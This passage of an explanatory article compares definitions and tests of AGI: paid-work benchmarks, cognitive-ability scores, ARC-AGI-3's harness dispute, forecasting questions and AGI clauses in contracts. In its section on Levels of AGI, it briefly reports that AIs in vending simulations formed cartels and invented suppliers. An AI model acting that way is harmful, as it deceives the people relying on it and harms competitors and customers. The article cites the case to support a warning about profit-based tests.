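Both scores include ties, so the pass marks are too similar to explain the gap. Brand and Burnham attribute it partly to RLI projects being longer. The Center for AI Safety's later results make this less likely, because models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models still could not do some short jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes.

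The type of output is a better explanation. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which are among the things language models do best. Evaluators can judge most RLI projects by looking or listening, and these projects often require an agent to operate graphical software and notice when something looks wrong. The agents work on Linux, which does not run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they must use less capable alternatives. Models would probably have done well at back-end development, the programming behind a website, but Mazeika and colleagues excluded it because their platform could not easily display it.

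GDPval favours the models' strengths and the RLI favours their weaknesses, so neither score is an estimate of how much paid work AI can do. A third test, APEX-Agents, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its designers deliberately made the tasks harder for models and hid the relevant documents among unrelated files. Opus 4.6 scored 30% on it, compared with 4% on the RLI, but the 30% doesn't represent performance on ordinary office work either.

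Newer models have since overtaken all the models that produced these scores. Scale Labs' leaderboard does not include the GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra is the best model in the world at using a computer, which should help with RLI projects if true. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* does include newer models, and tests them on professional tasks with checkable results from 55 branches of industry. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, and Astra has 42.6%, a difference of only four of the 122 public tasks. These scores can't be compared directly with the RLI's, but they suggest that the best models of late 2026 still fail more than half of a varied set of demanding professional tasks.

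### What paid tasks show that a venture does not

Running a shop tests an AI in one line of business, whereas GDPval covers 44 occupations and the RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Good results on both would therefore be much stronger evidence of general ability than a profitable shop. The two tests are also easy to repeat, because their briefs stay the same, unlike market conditions, and luck is less likely to explain a good result. A gambler might make $1 million on one bet but could hardly produce 240 acceptable designs by chance.

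Every project includes a professional's completed work for comparison. If a second freelancer received the same brief, some of the results would be worse than the first freelancer's, so 100% isn't the right benchmark for an AI's automation rate. The testers could measure how far Fable 5's 15.8% is from human performance by hiring a second group of freelancers and grading their work in the same way.

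The AI doesn't have to choose a goal in these tests. In the RLI, the professional who did the work also provided the brief, and the researchers checked that nothing was missing. Real clients often don't know what they want until they see a first draft, and an AI taking these tests can't ask the client questions. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even near-perfect scores would not mean AI could replace whole professions. People would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking results, as many programmers already do.

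The AI also doesn't have to find customers. The RLI excludes projects that require contact with clients. It also excludes search engine optimisation, which helps people find a website, because testers would have to wait to see whether it worked. Agents running real businesses have had the most trouble with this kind of work. A system could complete all 240 projects and still attract few users, like Saul, whose iPhone app ended the day with five new ones.

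Mazeika and colleagues also leave the money spent on failed attempts out of "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing all the projects. If the AI succeeds at a $200 project for $20, the saving is $180. If it spends $50 and fails, the formula uses the freelancer's price of $200, although a real client would have spent $250 and some time finding the fault. If Fable 5 spent its $150 limit on every project, it would cost $36,000 to produce 38 acceptable ones, or about $950 each, compared with an average of $633 when a person did the work. Actual spending was probably well below the limit, but a client would still have had to check and reject 202 pieces of work.

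### Whether pay is the right measure

Economic definitions have also drawn criticism for the values they contain. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, like health, that both describes and judges, so anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having. They find similar values in the Charter, Nilsson's employment test and Suleyman's business test. The Charter, for example, implies that work without economic value matters less. They accept values in a definition but want people to acknowledge and debate them.

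A definition weighted by pay leaves out unpaid work. Helping an old man to bathe counts when a care assistant is paid to do it, but not when his daughter does it for free. Pay also reflects bargaining power and scarcity. In the imaginary economy, a developer's job counts five times as much as a care assistant's, but few people would say it is five times as worthwhile or needs five times as much intelligence.

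Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived, which can affect company valuations and regulation. OpenAI wrote the Charter, built two of the tests described here and competes on them with its own models. Anthropic's models had the best launch scores on both SWE-Lancer and GDPval, so the tests don't obviously favour OpenAI. It would still be better for outsiders to select the tasks and grade the work.

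Defenders of economic measures can reply that governments need to know which jobs AI may change, whatever else people value. Mazeika and colleagues built the RLI partly because policymakers had no standard way to track automation. A minister planning retraining for graphic designers will learn more from a sample of design projects than from a reasoning test.

This is a good reason to measure paid work, but not to call the result AGI. The minister also needs data on what employers and clients do, because a capable system may create demand as well as replace workers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects, an increase that nobody could have predicted from an automation rate.

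Policy also affects people who work without pay, and statisticians can include their work by valuing it at the wage of a paid worker who does the same job. Suppose 40 more people in the imaginary economy look after relatives full time. At a care assistant's wage, their work is worth $1.2 million, which raises the total to $6.7 million. The AI's share falls from 55% to 45%, so it no longer does "most" of the work.

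## Definitions by cognitive abilities

Tests of cognitive abilities ignore earnings and score the reasoning, memory and perception behind paid and unpaid work alike.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, gives the most detailed definition of this kind. It requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who later denied that Astra meets the conventional definitions, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the test.

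The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, named after three psychologists, draws on more than a century of factor analysis. Researchers give many tests to many people and look for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, but vocabulary predicts less well how fast they can spot a letter on a page. This suggests that vocabulary and history depend on one broad ability and letter-spotting on another. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it.

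Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted the theory into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a perfect total is 100%.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
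| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story from two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
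| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with 19 of those points coming from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Storage, retrieval and speed did not improve. Retrieval stayed at 4 points partly because both models often made up facts, so neither earned the four points for accuracy. These models date from 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI has since released several stronger ones, so the totals don't describe the best systems of late 2026.

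Each domain consists of smaller tasks, many worth a single point. For example, a system earns the point for adaptation by making fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which it has to work out the rule for sorting cards and notice when the rule changes. For induction, it completes patterns like those in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test. A result below the human average earns nothing, a result between the 50th and 90th percentiles earns one point, and anything higher earns two. The testers present the patterns both as pictures and in words, so induction is worth up to four points.

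Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition less likely to become outdated than a fixed set of questions, and graders can reword a question if they suspect that a developer trained a model on it. But two graders may give the same model different totals, and readers have to decide which grader was more reasonable.

Most well-educated adults could not get a perfect total. Only about a tenth of the people used to set a test's percentiles reach the 90th percentile. The visual tasks include generating a short video of somebody typing. Hendrycks and his co-authors concede that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, so someone can have the general intelligence of ordinary people without scoring 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes another taxonomy of cognitive abilities, criticises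 existing tests for lacking robust comparisons with people. Giving all the tasks to a few hundred graduates would show what well-educated adults score.

### A high total without a memory

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. In this test, the AI receives some information, goes through about 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then answers questions in a new session with external tools switched off. It might have to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, match a voice to a name or encrypt a message with a cipher it learned two days before.

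*A Definition of AGI* warns that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and compares this to amnesia. Suppose such a system, perfect in the other nine domains, manages a shop. On Monday it learns that one supplier always delivers in the afternoon, that an assistant can't work on Thursdays, and that customers find the mugs too expensive. It handles all three well, but on Tuesday it has to learn them again, and it may tell the assistant to unpack a delivery that won't arrive for hours.

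Real agents compensate for this by keeping notes, but an agent has to remember that a note exists before it can look it up, as Luna's forgotten attendance policy showed. The closest task in the test requires an AI to apply a user's rules "consistently and unprompted over time". That task is worth one point, so a system with Luna's weakness could still score 99%.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue for switching off tools because workarounds hide the missing ability, though this may seem unfair since human shopkeepers also write things down. Feeding a model its whole history takes a lot of computation, can overload its attention and stops working once a task needs weeks of accumulated context. Searching a database retrieves stored facts but doesn't let a model build on its own experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights,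 the numbers that determine its behaviour, as it gains experience.

Poor memory doesn't explain every failure of a business agent. In the first Vending-Bench, agents with larger memories did worse. An agent that closes its business because a delivery is a few hours late has a problem with reasoning or adaptation. Researchers could find out which weakness matters most by grading several models on all ten domains and then having each run the same simulated shop.

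### Whether the scores should be added up

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) considers the ten-domain test a major improvement on narrow benchmarks but objects that it treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storage receives nine points from the two domains, the same as a system that scores 45% on each. Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions can be called generally intelligent. He also objects to testing a system only once, though the memory tasks do cover several days.

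Hendrycks and his co-authors partly agree. They compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest components, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the components' scores. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the full profile of scores with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the average and proposes a measure that takes account of how well the domains hold together. A simpler alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten percentages and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's percentages are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, so its geometric mean is

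(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0.

A geometric mean reflects GPT-5's missing memory but is too sensitive to small gains. If GPT-5 earned a single point for memory storage, perhaps by recalling one limerick, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 49%, while its ordinary total would rise from 57% to 58%. Requiring a minimum score in every domain would be easier to defend, because other abilities could not make up for the missing memory and a single point would not raise the score so much.

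Totals work better for people than for AI systems because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on one cognitive test usually does fairly well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common *g*, or general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this work. An educated adult who had perfect marks in mathematics but could not form new memories would probably have a neurological disorder. GPT-5 had this combination, so its total is a poor guide to any particular ability.

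### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, proposed a scale with several grades instead of a single threshold. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions and then separated performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many tasks it does that well). They call the scale "Levels of AGI" and compare it to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

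| Level | Standard | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system must reach its level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks add to its generality but aren't required. The researchers also want to judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because legal or ethical concerns may keep a capable system out of use.

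In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". It could write short essays about as well as a typical skilled adult but was weaker at most other tasks. Their table also lists this kind of model as a "Competent" narrow system for the tasks it did well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* mentions only the narrow rating and wrongly concludes that the framework denied the models any level of AGI.

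The scale also can't yet rate borderline systems clearly. Morris and colleagues admit that an unambiguous rating would require a standard set of tasks, which they don't supply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five grades of generality instead of two. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, they object to treating every system as either "narrow" or "general". A model that can do 40% of cognitive tasks well differs greatly from a chess program, but both would count as "narrow" because neither can do "most" cognitive tasks.

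Autonomy has a separate scale. As Aguilera Briones explains, it describes how people and a system work together and isn't a condition for reaching a level. An Expert system might draft advertisements for a shopkeeper to approve, or it might choose the stock, place the orders and answer the customers alone. Its level would be the same either way, but the second arrangement carries much more risk. Suleyman's test combines the two scales, so a failure could mean either that the system lacks ability or that it can't work for long without supervision.

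Morris and colleagues consider Suleyman's ACI test, turning $100,000 into $1 million, narrower than OpenAI's "economically valuable work", and warn that pursuing only profit could give an AI harmful incentives. In later vending simulations, AIs formed cartels and invented suppliers, which supports this warning. But Morris and colleagues praise the test's "ecological validity", meaning that its tasks resemble ones people value in real life, and think it may have more of it than many AI benchmarks.

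*Levels of AGI* also matches Suleyman's formulation to its "Competent AGI" level. This conflicts with Suleyman's *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, which places ACI between existing AI and AGI. The pass mark doesn't fit the level either. A Competent system matches the median skilled adult, and the Amazon figures suggest that the median seller makes far less than $1 million in a few months. A system that could reliably make that much would be Exceptional at retail, whatever its level at other tasks.

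### Learning a new task efficiently

In 2019 François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. A test of skill alone doesn't measure this efficiency. If one person learns fluent Portuguese in a year and another in ten, they would get the same mark on a language exam, although the first is clearly the better learner. Chollet was responding to programs that had become superhuman at games such as Go after enormous amounts of practice.

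The first ARC-AGI benchmark consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. But a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, and the ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, though the testers had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark.

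ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few controls but no instructions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

with a cap for systems that beat the human figure. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it earns 25% of the credit. Later levels count for more, because they require the player to combine earlier lessons. Opus 4.6 led the official results at launch in March 2026, with 0.5%.

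Only actions in the game count, so an AI can think for any length of time between moves. The foundation calls this rule an "opinionated decision", and the rule affects who looks more efficient. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt and $5 more for finishing. Astra learned from fewer moves than they did but cost about 19 times as much.

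The two ability tests also give learning very different weight. ARC-AGI-3 measures almost nothing else, while in *A Definition of AGI* induction and adaptation are together worth five points out of 100. GPT-5 earned two of those five, so full marks on both would raise its total only from 57% to 60%.

### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% with the standard harness, which discards the model's hidden reasoning after each move, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, which preserve it. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions. Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize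 replied that fair comparisons require a standard approach without settings from any one provider. By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score.

The harness had a larger effect than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than the 62.7% it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. The article also corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as if they came from the same test. In the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

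The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while OpenAI's setup is probably better for comparing Astra with people, who remember their plans from one move to the next. The preserved reasoning helps Astra within a game, but it doesn't show that Astra would remember the game a week later, as the memory tasks in *A Definition of AGI* require.

Preserving a model's reasoning is also different from telling it how to play. A harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. The researchers had supplied a strategy that happened to fit the first game, so the 97.1% partly reflected their own intelligence.

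Whether Astra passes depends on the harness. ARC Prize sets the pass mark at human-level efficiency, averaged across unseen games. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. In the standard harness, it fell well short of the pass mark. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could solve the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. It still declined to call Astra AGI, having said at the benchmark's launch that a top score would not prove AGI.

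Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for each level is the median among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't count. "Human parity", the phrase that Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize used in OpenAI's announcement, therefore means parity with successful players. Astra's lead over everyone who tried the games is probably larger.

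Researchers also disagree on what the games measure. Their designers wanted to test reasoning, not perception, and cite the 97.1% result as evidence that models can read the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the scores depend on perception, not planning. People see coloured shapes at a glance, while a model may have to reconstruct them from rows of numbers. If that is the main difficulty, a low score is weaker evidence about a model's ability to learn than the designers intended, and presenting the grid better could raise the score without improving the model's planning.

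### Coffee and a college degree

Some proposed tests use a single task that requires many abilities. In the coffee test, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the mugs, work out how to use the coffee maker and avoid scalding anyone. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) treats the test as a reminder that intelligence requires more than language and that people adapt well to new places. This reading conflicts with the view of Chen and colleagues that current language models already have general intelligence.

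The coffee-making test requires a body, which makes it harder to pass by reciting knowledge. A chatbot can explain how to make coffee without noticing that the jar is empty. But a failure may come from poor dexterity, and a paralysed person doesn't lack general intelligence. Passing isn't sufficient either, since a robot could work well only in kitchens. Marcus proposes five tasks for AGI: cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and translating mathematical proofs into symbols. Morris and colleagues welcome the attempt at a benchmark but doubt that passing all five would be enough.

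The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the robot college student test, in which a machine enrols at a university, takes classes as human students do and earns a degree. The test covers a broad range of abilities over several years. A student may have to use first-year statistics in a third-year project, work with classmates and recover from a bad term. Thousands of people take the same courses, so their results provide a human baseline.

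A language model may already have been trained on most of the textbooks, however, and could pass many exams without learning anything in class. The university would need to test it at enrolment and choose courses on material created after its training. A degree earned that way would be good evidence of long-term memory. Requiring a degree would still exclude generally intelligent people who never went to university.

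### Separate abilities and a business that lasts months

An ability profile can identify a weakness that wouldn't be visible in a business's accounts. A loss of $40,000 might come from bad arithmetic, poor memory or high rent, but a developer who sees a zero for memory storage knows what to fix. The tasks are also the same for every candidate, so another seller's success doesn't lower a system's score, and a rich sponsor or a famous name doesn't help a model on a memory test.

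But a profile doesn't show that the abilities work together for long. Some of its tasks do combine them, since understanding a film requires sight, hearing and working memory, but even the memory tests cover only about a week of experience. The pass marks also allow mistakes that would accumulate in a business. The planning point requires 90% accuracy on two benchmarks. If a manager made one important plan a week with a 90% chance of success each time, the chance of getting through 26 weeks without a failed plan would be

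0.9²⁶ ≈ 6%.

Almost every manager of a business venture would have to notice and repair a bad plan while rent was due and customers were waiting. A business venture mainly tests this ability, which the planning task does not score.

A developer could combine the ability tests with the business-venture test by grading an agent's ten abilities before it opens a shop, then comparing those scores with the mistakes it makes running the shop. If the agent got full marks for applying rules it had learned a week earlier but forgot its staff handbook in the third month, the memory test would need a longer delay between learning and testing.

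## How the definition changes forecasts and contracts

People who forecast AGI or write it into a contract must choose one test, and their choice can move the date by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 under one definition of human-level AI and 2116 under another.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2025, covered two targets. "High-level machine intelligence", in Aguilera Briones's paraphrase, means that unaided machines accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" applies the same standard to every occupation. Both definitions are based on paid work, but they are much stricter than the one in OpenAI's Charter, which requires only "most" work and doesn't mention cost.

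The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together if an occupation consists of tasks. A nurse, for example, takes blood pressure, changes dressings and calms worried relatives. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do the nurse's whole job.

The two phrases may have made people imagine different things. "Every task" may suggest translating a letter or fixing a bug, while "every occupation" may suggest a surgeon or a primary school teacher, whom many people can't imagine a machine replacing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, explains that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Deployment does take time, because a hospital has to buy the machines, satisfy regulators and retrain its staff.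 But slow deployment is a poor explanation for the different answers, because the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

| Target | Median in the 2022 survey | Median in the 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |
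| Gap between the two | 104 years | 69 years | |

According to the RAND report, small changes in wording can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the target is the same. The gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations is roughly five to seven times as large.

A median also doesn't show how uncertain the respondents were. The same survey's forecast included a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. A journalist could therefore accurately quote 2027, 2047 or 2116 from that survey.

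Differences in definition don't explain all the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. The RAND report notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. It also finds that forecasts have moved earlier under several different definitions. It is therefore easier to interpret how forecasts change for one fixed question than to compare dates given for two different questions.

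### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus has one question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and another on when the first "general" AI system will. On October 26, 2026, the median date for the first question was September 3, 2027, from about 1,800 forecasters, and the median for the second was November 8, 2030, from about 1,900. Both questions require a single system to meet four criteria. The criteria for weakly general AI come from an early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The criteria for general AI come from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on a site where people bet play money.

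| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | At least 90% on puzzles about ambiguous sentences | At least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
| Technical skill | The 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | At least 90% of interview-level programming problems right on the first attempt |
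| Learning or manual skill | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions |

Neither question includes paid work or a business venture. A system could qualify for both and still lose money on every mug it sold.

#### Weakly general AI

*On the Loebner Silver Prize* explains that nobody can now win the silver medal because the contest was last held in 2019, without judges. The criterion requires only a test "of the type" that would have won the medal, so someone could organise a similar one, but forecasters have to guess what would count. GPT-4.5, which judges chose as the human in 73% of five-minute games, might already qualify if short conversations with students and online workers are enough. If the judges must know how to expose a machine, it probably doesn't. The post considers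 this the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous".

The sentence puzzles test common sense. For example, in "The jar didn't fit in the box because it was too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the jar. Current models can very probably reach 90% on them, since GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing in *A Definition of AGI*.

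The required SAT score, which was 600 in 2016, is not an obstacle either, because language models have since won gold medals at mathematical olympiads. But the system must work from pictures of the exam pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers rarely publish a list of what is in the huge collections of web text they train models on, so a model could easily be good enough at mathematics without anyone outside the company being able to confirm that it qualifies.

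Montezuma's Revenge is harder to judge. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that new models can learn an unfamiliar game quickly. But those games wait for the player to move, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge the character can run into a skull while the model is still thinking. The model may also have read a guide to the game, which would make the limit of 100 hours of practice less demanding than it was meant to be.

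Finally, a single system must do all of this and be able to explain, for instance, its reasoning on an SAT problem, so a bundle of four separate programs would not qualify.

#### General AI

The Turing test for general AI resembles the one in the Kurzweil and Kapor wager, and both last two hours. None of the recent trials described earlier would qualify. The criterion requires a system to pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough, so a system could qualify by luck.

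The model car requires a robot, or at least software that can control one. As with the coffee test, a system might fail because its robot handles objects poorly. Forecasters may expect this criterion to take the longest. In October 2025, the median date in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 10, 2029. In August 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032. A demonstration can't resolve the second question until a system meets all four of its criteria, so forecasters probably expected something other than conversation to cause the delay.

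The question set and the programming problems are closer to what current models do well. But a system with perfect knowledge would fail the question set if more than a quarter of the official answers in any one subject were wrong. The programming criterion counts only the first attempt. If five attempts were allowed, a system that solves each problem half the time would solve 97% of them (1 − 0.5⁵) instead of half.

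Combining criteria also makes probabilities hard to estimate. Suppose each of four criteria has an 80% chance of being met by the end of 2028. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If one breakthrough would satisfy them all, the chance is 80%. The lowest possible chance is 20%.

The two questions also set different human standards for machines. The criteria for weakly general AI are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person. Those for general AI need only be achievable by "at least some humans", so the person who can build the Ferrari may not be the one who can solve the programming problems.

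### What the Metaculus dates mean

Metaculus's range for weakly general AI began on September 23, 2026, a month before the date of the forecast, so forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that the resolution date had already passed. The question resolves to the day when developers first publicly described the system, even if nobody confirms until later that it meets the criteria. Some of these forecasts may be out of date. Otherwise, the forecasters believe that an existing system, perhaps Astra, already qualifies, which someone could settle by running the tests, without further progress in AI.

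The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. In August 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 19, 2027. By June 2026, it had moved 14 months later, to June 23, 2028, even though models had improved greatly. Forecasters may have begun to doubt that anyone would run the required tests. By October, the date had moved almost ten months earlier, and the date for general AI had moved from February 2033 to November 2030.

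Another forecast shows how differently people understand these terms. Metaculus also asks how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence, and the median is 28.1 months. Taken literally, adding that to September 2027 means an AI far beyond human ability would arrive in January 2030, about ten months before the median date for the first general AI system, which has to be able to assemble a model car. However, medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence.

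Two sites can also report different dates for identical criteria. The expected date on Manifold's copy of the general AI question was in 2036. That market had only 23 traders, and an expected date is an average, so a few very late forecasts can pull it well past the median.

Some people think that even the stricter question is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model that can't develop truly new capabilities might still pass. The very few traders who took part put the chance that the Metaculus question would prove too weak at 76%. The market's creator will decide the answer by whether the winning system feels general enough to call AGI, which brings back the personal judgement that an operational definition was meant to replace.

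The median forecasts on Metaculus are 2027 for weakly general AI and 2030 for general AI, while the survey medians are 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The gap between the two sources isn't only due to definitions, because different people answered about three years apart. The gap between the two survey dates is better evidence of how much the definition matters, since Grace and colleagues asked both questions in the same survey.

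Someone who reads "AGI by 2027" and prepares for mass unemployment may therefore be preparing for the wrong event. The RAND report recommends that governments choose observable triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as when AI can complete several-week software projects by itself or when it automates more than half of AI research. Neither trigger depends on the definition of AGI.

### A forecasting question on the $100,000 test

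Suleyman's forecasts have been hard to score because his test leaves so many terms open. A forecaster could write a question that settles them in advance:

*Will an AI agent pass the $100,000 venture test in a trial that starts before January 1, 2029?*

1. Before the trial starts, a developer publicly registers ten ventures, each with its own $100,000, and names the model that will run them. The developer must publish all ten results, and only each developer's first trial counts.
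2. At least four of the ten ventures finish with $1 million or more.
3. Each venture lasts 180 days. An auditor counts the money 90 days later, after most refunds and complaints have arrived.
4. Only cash counts. The auditor subtracts tax, loans, unpaid bills, wages and the list price of all computing. Unsold stock is worth nothing.
5. The money must come from selling the public a product that the agent designed. Gambling, financial trading and sales to anyone with a stake in the result do not count.
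6. People may sign documents and do physical work, and the venture pays them market rates. They may not suggest products, prices, suppliers or advertising. The auditor receives every message between them and the agent.
7. The venture trades under a new name and does not advertise that an AI runs it.
8. A venture fails if the auditor finds that it broke the law where it is registered or where it sells.
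9. The question names an independent auditor and a replacement. If nobody completes a registered trial by January 1, 2030, the question closes without an answer.

The second clause requires at least four passes in ten independent ventures, which is hard to achieve by luck. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 10% chance of a tenfold return on each venture, and so at most a 1.3% chance of meeting the requirement. A system that passes half its ventures would meet it in 83% of trials. The ten stakes total $1 million, compared with $6 million for sixty ventures. But this question is about reliable success, so a system that passes 5% of its ventures would almost certainly fail, even if it were better at retail than most people.

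The limit of one trial per developer matters for the same reason. A developer who ran fifty trials with a gambling agent would have about a 47% chance of getting four passes in at least one of them.

The fifth clause also protects the forecast from manipulation by forecasters. On a site with real-money betting, a trader who stood to win enough could buy thousands of the agent's products to push a venture past $1 million.

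The last clause covers the case where nobody runs the test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone completes a trial, and a 20% chance that the agent passes if they do. Without the clause, the right forecast would be 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, and most of the doubt would be about whether any company wants to spend the money. With it, the forecast is 20% and is about what the agent can do. A separate question could cover whether anyone completes a trial.

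The Loebner Prize shows why it helps to name a replacement auditor. A question that depends on one organisation can become impossible to resolve if that organisation closes or loses interest.

### Contracts that depend on AGI

The definition of AGI can be worth billions of dollars in a contract, whereas a Metaculus user who makes a mistaken forecast loses some points. According to *Pathways to AGI*, leaked documents tied AGI to profit in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, so that OpenAI could not declare AGI until ChatGPT had generated $100 billion in profits. The threshold mattered because Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, would not be able to benefit from AGI that OpenAI developed.

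A sum of money is an attractive test for two companies that define AGI differently, because accountants can measure profit. *Pathways to AGI* quotes Suleyman, writing for Microsoft, that people often see AGI as the point where AI matches human performance at "all tasks". A system that outperformed people at 60% of economically valuable work would be AGI under OpenAI's Charter but not under the definition Suleyman describes.

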